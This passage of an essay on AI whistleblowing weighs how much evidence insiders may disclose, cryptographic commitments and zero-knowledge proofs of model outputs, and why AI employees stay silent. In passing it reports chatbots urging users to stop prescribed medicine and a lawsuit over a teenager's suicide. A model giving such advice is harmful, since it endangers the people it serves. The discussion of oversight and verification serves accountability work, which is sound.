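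She lost her retaliation claim in a federal appeals court. Law360's *When Taking Health Information Is 'Protected Activity'* (2014), written by two lawyers who represent employers, explains that the judges found her conduct unreasonable because she had sent the emails indiscriminately and put patients' privacy at risk. The emails weren't related to Brewster's lawsuit, and she never gave them to his lawyers. The court said the law would have protected her if the company had fired her for producing them in response to a subpoena.

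Aldrich had a better reason than most employees to fear that evidence would disappear, since she had an email telling her to delete it. This justified saving that email, and perhaps others about Brewster, but not every message containing a patient's details. HIPAA's whistleblower provision wouldn't have covered the transfer either, because she sent the information to herself rather than to an overseer or a lawyer.

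The employee in the Vannoy case, whose files included other people's Social Security numbers, eventually won his retaliation claim, according to Law360. He relied on a different law and had given documents to the tax authorities to support a whistleblower complaint, whereas Aldrich's emails didn't support any report. His win doesn't establish that the Social Security numbers were necessary. But together the cases suggest that a court will tolerate some exposure of bystanders' data when the material supports a real report to an official, and very little otherwise.

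### When the complaint is about privacy

An employee can often report the misuse of personal data without copying any. Traci Tamiko Eto, a former research director at the American hospital system Mayo Clinic, sued it for retaliation in July 2026. She says she warned her supervisors in early 2024 that some processes for removing patients' identities from their data had not gone through proper internal review. According to MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026), she alleges that a supervisor didn't dispute the substance of her warning but said that a new review would slow research and make Mayo lose its competitive advantage.

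Her lawsuit also alleges that the team behind Mayo's digital assistant, MAYA, deleted unfavourable results and used an unapproved device that compromised data security. Ten other whistleblower reports raised similar concerns, including an allegation that researchers tried to disguise a 67% error rate. MedCity News (2026) reports that Mayo wouldn't comment on the litigation but said its research complies with the law.

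Neither outlet reports that Eto took any patient records, and she wouldn't need them to support her complaint about the missing review. The review board's files should show what it examined and when. Patient data would become relevant if Mayo proved that a review had taken place and the dispute turned to whether the process worked. An expert might then try to re-identify people in a sample, which would be much safer on Mayo's systems than on a former employee's laptop.

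A class action claims that Dayton Children's Hospital let the vendor of an AI transcription tool take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The contract and a log of file transfers would be better evidence of this than the recordings, which would mostly show what patients told their doctors.

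### What a report about harm to users needs

Conversations matter more when the allegation is that a model harms its users, but even then a count is often the best place to start. An employee whose job includes reviewing chats might find that the model urged someone to stop taking prescribed medicine in 12 of a random sample of 1,000 chats. The true rate is then probably between about 0.6% and 2.1%, or roughly 6,000 to 21,000 chats per million. She can report this, along with how she drew the sample and what she counted as harmful, without sending any chats. She should be careful with small groups, though, because even a count can identify someone if it is as specific as "one user, a judge in a small town".

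The developer may reply that she misclassified the chats, and an official would then have to read some. A few redacted conversations could settle that dispute, though they can't show how common the problem is. Because the complaint is about what the model wrote, she can keep its answers and summarise the user's side. But a model often repeats what the user told it, and an answer that looks reckless may make sense once the reader knows the question. If she changes someone's age or city to hide their identity, she should say so, or the developer will accuse her of inventing the exchange.

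Users or their families can also supply conversations themselves. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025 using chats they had found on his phone, so nobody had to leak them. An employee shouldn't look up users in the company's records to ask for permission, because that also uses their data. A regulator or lawyer can invite people to come forward instead. Those who do may not be typical users, and their consent doesn't cover the relatives and friends they wrote about.

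Large collections of chats should normally be disclosed through a court or a regulator. The *New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI over copyright, and in late 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Whether or not the sample needed to be that big, a court can restrict who sees it and punish anyone who misuses it, which an employee disclosing the same files on her own can't do.

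In the invented example, the chat logs are irrelevant to the missing test, so the AI Office would probably have to delete them, and the evaluator would have no good defense against a data protection claim. But if her ordinary work showed that members of the public were already getting dangerous help from the released model, she could report how many such chats she had seen, with their dates and conversation numbers, and ask the office to make the developer preserve the chats. She still shouldn't name the users, because some may be students or novelists and she has no way to tell which.

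## Can cryptographic proofs replace handing over the material?

A whistleblower who sends a summary instead of the record is asking the regulator to trust her. Cryptography can reduce how much the regulator has to trust her, because it lets people prove certain facts about a file without showing the file. She can use some of these methods on her own, but the ones that prove facts about the model itself need the developer's cooperation.

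### Fixing a file without showing it

A hash function is a public formula that turns any file into a short number, usually 32 bytes long. Changing one comma produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same number with a modern function. The number, called a hash, can therefore serve as a commitment, meaning it fixes the file's content without revealing it. If the evaluator in the invented example gives her lawyer the hash of the dated results table today and produces the table next year, anyone can hash the table and check that she hasn't changed it.

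A commitment gives its content away to anyone who can guess that content. Suppose a whistleblower commits to the sentence "The model gave usable help in 31 of 50 attempts." Only 51 scores are possible, so someone who guesses the wording can hash all 51 versions in less than a second and find the match. To prevent this, she adds 32 random bytes to the sentence before hashing it and keeps them secret. Nobody can try every possible value of those bytes. She hands them over when she reveals the sentence, and if she loses them, she can no longer prove what she committed to.

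She can date the hash by sending it to a trusted timestamping service, which signs it together with the time and never sees the file. EU law presumes that a timestamp from an officially approved service is accurate. The timestamp would help if the developer accused her of inventing the table after it fired her. It wouldn't show that the table is genuine, since she could have invented it earlier. She could also have timestamped several tables and revealed the one that suited her, so a hash is more convincing if she includes it in her first message to the regulator.

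She may not need to take the table. She can add the padding and compute the hash at work, then leave with only the hash and the padding. In her tip, she tells the regulator where the file is, and once the developer hands it over, an official repeats the calculation. If the hashes match, the regulator received exactly the file she saw. A mismatch is weaker evidence, because re-saving a spreadsheet can change the file without changing any scores. The hash is also useless if the developer deletes every copy, so it can't replace a copy when she has a specific reason to fear that. But the hash reveals none of the developer's secrets, so taking it is much easier to defend than taking a copy of the file.

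### One record out of 10,000

A hash tree does the same for a large collection, and lets someone reveal one item at a time. For an evaluation with 10,000 records, it works like this:

1. Add separate random padding to each record and hash it.
2. Hash the results in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, and continue until a single hash, called the root, remains. Thirteen rounds of pairing can handle only 8,192 records, while fourteen can handle 16,384, so this tree needs fourteen, with blanks in the unused places.
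3. Publish or timestamp the root.
4. To reveal one record later, hand over the record, its padding and the 14 hashes that it meets on the way up. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 448 bytes.
5. The recipient recomputes the 14 steps and checks that they end at the root.

The recipient learns that the record belonged to the committed set, but not what the other 9,999 records contain. The padding also prevents the recipient from testing guesses about the neighbouring record against its hash, which is one of the 14.

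A tree also lets the regulator, rather than the whistleblower, choose which records to open, which makes cherry-picking harder. If 5% of the records contained dangerous help, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them only about 0.6% of the time. But the tree can't prove that the records were real, or that nobody removed the worst ones before computing the root.

Someone must still hold the records to open them. An employee who keeps all 10,000 so that she can reveal one discloses very little, but she has still acquired all of them, and the EU Directive's immunity wouldn't cover the records she never reports. The tree therefore suits a developer or regulator better than an employee acting alone.

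### Emails and web pages with parts hidden

A redacted email is easy to fake. Many mail servers attach a digital signature, called DKIM, to the messages they send, and the sender's domain publishes the key for checking it. The signature covers the text and most of the headers, so a saved email contains evidence of which domain sent it. Ordinary redaction destroys that evidence because removing even one word makes the signature invalid.

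ZK Email, a project that makes tools for this problem, checks the signature on the complete email inside a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The sender of the proof can then reveal selected parts of the email and hide the rest. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the step that matches patterns in the text. With such a tool, the evaluator could prove that an email from the developer's domain contained an instruction to omit the failed test, while hiding the names and any legal advice.

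The proof shows which domain sent the email but not who wrote it, so a message from a hijacked account would pass. Hiding words can also reverse the meaning of the rest. If "we must never" is hidden, a regulator might see only "leave out the failed test", so regulators should insist on whole paragraphs. The evaluator needs the original email with its headers to make the proof, so she still has to justify copying it. Some company systems don't sign messages between colleagues, and old emails can become impossible to check. XION Foundation's *XION's Protocol-Level ZK Verification and On-Chain Email Authentication*, which promotes a rival way of storing the keys, notes that Gmail changes its keys periodically and an old one may disappear from the public directory.

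Web pages are harder to prove because a browser and a website protect their connection with a shared key, so someone who saves a page could use the key to forge a different one. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a page saved this way to a screenshot. TLSNotary's software adds a witness, which takes part in the connection while the page loads but can't read the contents. The person can then reveal part of the page and prove that it matches what the site sent. Nobody can add a witness afterwards. Anyone else checking the proof also has to trust that the witness didn't help fake the session, though using several independent witnesses reduces that risk.

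The evaluator could in principle use this to prove that the developer's internal results page showed a certain score. But she would bring an outsider into a connection to her employer's systems, which the developer could plausibly call a security breach. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, also warns that a site that serves false data produces a valid record of false data. The method seems better suited to users. If a chatbot told someone to stop taking prescribed medicine, she could load the conversation from her own account and prove what the chatbot wrote without showing the rest of the chat.

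### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours, though they look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were really the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red and which is green.

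Proofs about AI models also rely on random challenges that a cheat would almost certainly fail. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main parts. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model and records every intermediate value as a whole number. It then has to prove to a checker, who never sees the weights, that these values follow from the weights and the input. Most of a model's work is very long sums. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, each with a new random challenge, so a sum of about a million terms needs only 20 rounds. For steps that are awkward to write as sums, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.

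*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test scores. The developer proves that each answer came from the model, then publishes the proofs with the score and a hash of the weights. An extra proof can show the score without the answers, which would suit a test with dangerous answers. A user can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from a model with the same hash. The paper demonstrates the method on small models, including one patterned on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

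### What the proofs cost now

Until recently these proofs were too slow for large models. According to Xia and colleagues, the 2024 system zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). A year later, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reported proving a single run of the far smaller GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that its responses came from that model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team tested FlashProve on a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved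 the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor.

| System | Model size | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | About 2.6 | Under 200 kB | 2.4 seconds, for a 7-billion model | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | About 44 | About 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | About 110 | About 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |

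The speeds aren't strictly comparable, because the hardware differs and the systems prove different things. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, while a FlashProve proof by default covers only the next token after a stretch of text. An optional FlashProve setting applies a looser check to every token of a reply.

Proving 4,096 tokens with Sable takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents. Proving fifty test answers of that length would take about 77 minutes and cost $3.20, and proving 10,000 would take almost 11 days on one processor and cost $640. A large developer could easily afford either. But each proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve avoids the leak, but takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally.

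A faster method checks only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to the record of a computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens selected parts. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 388 seconds. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on an assumption about how easily different models' internal values can be told apart, and its proof exposes some of the weights.

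### Training data and secure hardware

Proofs about training are further behind. Xia and colleagues report that one system takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of light fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a thousand steps would take 34 to 69 hours. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove that a finished model reaches a claimed training score on inputs that an auditor chose, without proving every step. The developer can reuse its commitment to the weights in later audits. Proving the score for a 13-billion-parameter model would take an estimated 131 seconds.

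These methods can't show everything a model has learned from. A developer could truthfully prove that it fine-tuned a model on harmless files even if the model had learned about pathogens in an earlier run that the proof didn't cover. Proving that a file was included is much easier. If a developer had committed to a billion training files in a hash tree, someone with one file, its padding and 30 hashes (960 bytes) could prove that the file was among them. That would be strong evidence if, say, the file contained patients' medical records.

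Secure hardware offers a faster alternative. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran. The auditor doesn't see the weights, and the program can release a score without showing the developer the questions or including the dangerous answers.

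Everyone then has to trust the company that made the chip. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that they must also trust the chip's internal software and its resistance to snooping, and that the method works only on certain processors. In 2024, researchers demonstrated an attack called BadRAM, which defeated AMD's version with brief physical access and about $10 of equipment. AMD then patched it. A developer under investigation may own the machine, so a regulator would do better to use hardware in a building that the developer doesn't control.

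### Where a valid proof falls short

A proof concerns the committed model, which may not be the one people use. FlashProve and Sable replace a model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version of one model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. That may be close enough for many purposes, but a model near a safety limit could pass in one version and fail in the other. Song argues that an honest provider might be unable to prove an answer it gave. FlashProve-Next checks samples of the original computation instead, but its default settings tolerate faults in almost half of that computation.

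A valid proof is also of little use if the test is badly designed. If the questions are too easy, the developer can prove a perfect safety score that an unsafe model could also get. If people graded the answers, the proof shows what the model wrote but not whether the graders judged it correctly.

A proof about the published tests cannot answer the evaluator's complaint, because the developer could prove every score in its report and still have hidden a failed test.

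She also couldn't easily produce a proof of the failed test herself. Making one requires authorised access to the weights, which she has only for testing, and running FlashProve would take about 39 minutes of preparation on her employer's expensive hardware. Even then, unless the developer has published a commitment to its weights, she could prove only that some model gave those answers, not that the developer's model did.

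Courts have some experience with hashes. Under Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify that a digital copy is authentic, typically by comparing hashes. The rule doesn't mention zero-knowledge proofs, and a regulator that received one might not know how to use it. Software can check the proof in seconds, but an expert would have to explain which statement it proves. For the same reason, a developer is unlikely to succeed by arguing that the evaluator didn't need to disclose the results table because she could have sent a proof. She could reasonably doubt that an official would understand one, which should be enough under the EU test.

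### Commitments before a dispute

An employee acting alone can already use the padded hash and the timestamp. They work best when she also tells the regulator where to find a file it can demand. A signed email can help if she already holds it lawfully. Audits in secure hardware and proofs about models are practical for small and medium-sized tests when the developer cooperates, but a developer with something to hide has little reason to cooperate.

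A legal duty to publish commitments in advance would make the proofs much more useful. Legislators could add a hash of each released model's weights and a numbered log of dangerous-capability tests to what SB 53 already makes large developers publish. The developer would log a padded hash of the plan before each test and a padded hash of the results afterwards. The hashes would reveal no questions or scores and would take almost no computation.

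In the invented case, the log might contain 17 biological tests while the published report describes 16. The evaluator could then tell the regulator to ask for the missing entry, and wouldn't have to copy anything. The developer couldn't quietly change the result, because the new version wouldn't match the hash. The developer might claim to have lost the padding, so the law should treat that claim as a refusal to hand over the record.

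A dishonest developer could leave a test out of the log, and hashes can't reveal the omission. But an employee who took part in the test could report its date and who ran it, and the regulator could then check whether the log has an entry for it.

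## Do necessity tests deter people who should report?

Critics of necessity tests object that the tests will keep many people from reporting, including some with good evidence. A whistleblower has to decide how much to send before she knows what the regulator already has, and a court may review that decision years later, when it can see which pages mattered. She may lose her legal protection if she sends too much, but the regulator may do nothing if she sends too little.

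Judges in Luxembourg held it against Raphaël Halet that his documents, viewed in hindsight, had added nothing essential to the debate. His later victory at the European Court of Human Rights may not make such decisions easier to predict. Yurttagül (2024), in *ECtHR GC Judgment in Halet v. Luxembourg*, points out that judges can now weigh harm to purely private interests, such as the reputation of the employer's clients. Employees can seldom estimate that harm before disclosing anything.

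### An illustrative model

Some invented numbers show how the deterrent might work. Suppose that getting the regulator to act is worth 100 points to a whistleblower, losing her protection costs her 100, and the trouble of reporting at all costs her 10. Staying silent scores 0. The value of each way of reporting is then:

Value = 100 × chance of action − 100 × chance of losing protection − 10

| Option | Chance of action | Chance of losing protection | Value |
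|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Summary only | 10% | 2% | −2 |
| Targeted documents | 40% | 10% | 20 |
| Bulk copying | 45% | 60% | −25 |
| Targeted documents under a vague test | 40% | 35% | −5 |

When the test is clear, her best choice is to send targeted documents. If the test is so vague that she estimates a 35% risk of losing protection, sending the same documents scores −5 and silence becomes her best choice, even though her evidence is just as good and the regulator is just as likely to act on it. With these numbers, she stops reporting once her estimate passes 30%.

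Someone who cares more about the danger might report anyway. If action were worth 200 points to her, targeted documents would score 35 even under the vague test. A vague test is therefore most likely to deter people who are worried but undecided.

Other fears can have the same effect. If the test is clear but she thinks the regulator has only a 15% chance of acting, targeted documents again score −5. They also score −5 if she expects colleagues and managers to make her life so unpleasant that reporting subtracts 35 points instead of 10. So we can't tell from silence alone whether a necessity test caused it.

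### What AI insiders say

In 2025 AIWI ran an anonymous survey of people working at leading AI companies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described the early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, and none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it. More than 90% knew of no organisation that supports whistleblowers. About 55% were unaware of a whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have.

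Koch gave no sample size. AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protection, recruited respondents partly through its own network, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. AIWI and Coventry University have since opened a more careful survey, which includes questions that only a real insider should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

Some of the 2025 answers do concern legal uncertainty. One respondent, quoted in *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, knew of no government channel and believed that using one "would have breached the confidentiality agreements". That may have been wrong, since courts don't always enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but a mistaken belief deters people as much as a correct one. Another respondent, quoted by AIWI, wanted a channel where sharing information was certain to be "both authorized and appropriate".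 Both people were unsure whether they could share anything at all, rather than how much they could share.

The respondents' fears probably had little to do with written necessity tests. Most leading AI companies are American, and few of the American laws that might protect their staff contain such a test. Vague case law on copying may have worried some respondents, but contracts seem a more likely source of the fear.

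### OpenAI's agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI's 2024 agreements show that a contract can be a strong deterrent. Departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

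Whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. According to *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, published by their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, they alleged that the agreements required employees to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up federal whistleblower rewards. An employee who believed the consent requirement was binding would not have felt safe sending a regulator even one page. SEC Rule 21F-17 already prohibits such terms for reports of securities violations, but employees who haven't heard of the rule could still be deterred.

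Kokotajlo later said that he and his wife had wanted to know whether they were "legally in the clear", and that this mattered to them separately from retaliation or losing money. This is only one person's account, published by a law firm that is campaigning for the federal whistleblower bill, but it is good evidence that legal doubt can be a burden in itself.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They argued that employees should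 remain free to go to the public until such a process existed, as Computer Weekly reported.

In the letter, the signatories accepted that people raising concerns should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, which is close to a necessity test. They objected to contracts that silenced them completely and to laws that did not address dangers arising from legal conduct.

### Other reasons for silence

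Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblower cases from other industries, dating from 1978 to 2020 and chosen at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Social pressure was a deterrent in at least 47% of the cases, fear of retaliation in 43%, doubt that anyone would act in 40% and fear of legal consequences in 17%.

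Beri and Baker couldn't tell whether legal fear was present in 13 of the 30 cases, so although it looks like the weakest of the four, its true share could be as high as 60%. The category also covers every kind of legal trouble, not just the risk of disclosing too much. More importantly, the sample consists of notable whistleblowers, all of whom eventually reported, so it leaves out anyone whom a vague law silenced completely.

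The fear of retaliation was realistic, since employers retaliated in at least 57% of the cases. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the interview research described in University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, said the engineers knew and cared about ethical problems but worked in organisations where raising them harmed people professionally. A clearer rule on documents would do little to prevent that harm. Ganz and Koch call the belief that nothing will happen the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. They cite no study for this ranking, but it fits the AIWI survey, in which every respondent doubted the government.

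Legal uncertainty may also push people towards the press instead of silencing them. AIWI has documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of AI insiders raising concerns, and found that anonymous reports through journalists far outnumbered public disclosures over the previous year. One respondent to its survey thought an anonymous leak might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. Anonymous leakers rely on not getting caught, so a necessity test has little influence on how much they hand over. A strict test could therefore make a company's secrets less safe if it drives people from regulators to the press.

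Necessity tests probably deter fewer people than retaliation, contracts and doubt about the authorities do. They may matter more for someone who has already decided to report and is choosing what to attach. None of these studies measured that choice.

### Why keep a limit at all?

A law with no limit would also change what people take. If every way of reporting in the model carried the same 2% risk of losing protection, targeted documents would score 28 and bulk copying 33, so the whistleblower would do best to take everything she could reach. Some of that material could harm people uninvolved in the wrongdoing, such as users whose private chats were in the same folder. A thief could also take model weights, send a copy to an official and claim to be a whistleblower.

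*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues that the fear about trade secrets is overblown. It points out that a safety test's result may not be secret even if the method is, and that there are few known cases of whistleblowers harming a company by revealing its secrets. In the exceptions it identifies, the secret was part of the wrongdoing. At the blood-testing company Theranos, for example, three whistleblowers revealed that the technology didn't work.

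This is reassuring about ordinary business secrets, but the law already punishes many of these disclosures, so their rarity doesn't show what people would do without any limit on disclosure. Allowing disclosure only to regulators would keep most secrets from competitors. Officials would still see users' private data, though, and hackers could steal model weights or weapon instructions from the regulators.

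The case for a strict limit is therefore strong for model weights, weapon instructions and users' personal data. It is much weaker for results tables and emails about a decision, because a regulator can ignore any it doesn't need.

### Making the limit easier to follow

Legislators could start by judging a disclosure on what the person reasonably believed when she made it. Ganz and Koch would ask whether someone with similar expertise in the same circumstances would have believed it too. A court would then compare the evaluator in the invented example with another evaluator, not with a biologist or a trade secrets lawyer. Ganz and Koch apply this standard to whether the information is true, and a drafter should extend it to how much the person sent, as the EU Directive already does. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the main proposals pending in Congress in August 2026, including an amendment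 to the annual defence bill proposed by Senators Grassley and Coons, also used a reasonable-belief standard.

A generous standard has drawbacks. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider compared protection rules in a laboratory experiment. When protection depended only on what employees believed, they made more reports, both true and false, and the false ones weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate. Stricter protection based on facts reduced these problems. The experiment was about proof rather than the number of documents, but a regulator that receives many irrelevant files might also investigate less.

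Legislators could also follow the EU Directive and make a whistleblower liable only for the surplus material. Suppose this reduced the model's penalty for a mistake from 100 points to 30. Targeted documents would then score 19.5 even under the vague test, almost as much as they did under the clear one. But bulk copying would score 17, which leaves her little reason to be selective. Liability should therefore depend on the harm, with little or none for a few irrelevant emails and full liability for weights or a thousand private chats.

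A published list of acceptable evidence would reduce the uncertainty more directly. A regulator could announce that it always accepts dated test results, incident summaries and messages about a release decision, and that nobody should send weights or weapon instructions unless the regulator asks for them. If the list lowered the risk in the model from 35% back to 10%, targeted documents would again be the best choice. The list would have its full effect only if the legislature made it binding on courts, but even an informal list would help an employee show that her belief was reasonable.

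Employees might assume that the list prohibited everything it left out, and a company could start recording its test results in a form that the list didn't mention. The regulator should describe the kind of information it accepts, not the type of file, and update the list as companies' practices change.

Confidential advice can help with cases that no list covers. OAISIS, now called AIWI, introduced such a service in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) and still runs it. An employee sends a question anonymously, leaving out confidential information and her employer's name. Staff vet the question and pass it to independent experts, and she decides what to do with their answers. This suits the many insiders who doubt their own judgement of a risk. But experts who can't see the evidence can give only a general answer, and they can't tell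 her which documents the law allows her to send.

A whistleblower needs a lawyer's advice. Koch described a Google researcher who had raised concerns about research misconduct and later lost their job. The researcher happened to have used a word in some emails, which Koch remembered as "fraud", and it helped bring the complaint under whistleblower law. A lawyer could have suggested that wording from the start. AIWI refers people to groups that arrange free legal help, and the EU AI Office offers advice on the reporting process. Beri and Baker recommend that any AI whistleblower office include an advice body, partly to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred.

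Advice from inside the company is a poor substitute. One respondent to AIWI's survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider says in AIWI's *AI Companies*, which calls for companies to publish their policies, that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for running its channels through the legal team that would also defend the company. OpenAI's revised policy puts its compliance team in charge, according to a January 2026 article quoted by AIWI.

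Independent advice would not have to be expensive. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the most serious AI risks to spot them, and that perhaps dozens will ever need to raise one outside their company. A small office could give each of them individual attention.

In the invented example, the evaluator could ask an expert through Third Opinion whether a fault in a test could plausibly explain a score three times the limit, without naming the model or the developer. She could then ask a lawyer whether to attach the results table or only describe it. OpenAI's 2026 dismissals are a reason to keep such conversations anonymous or legally privileged, since an employer can accuse someone simply of talking to outsiders. She should also keep a dated note of the advice in a safe place, because a court may later ask what she had reason to believe.
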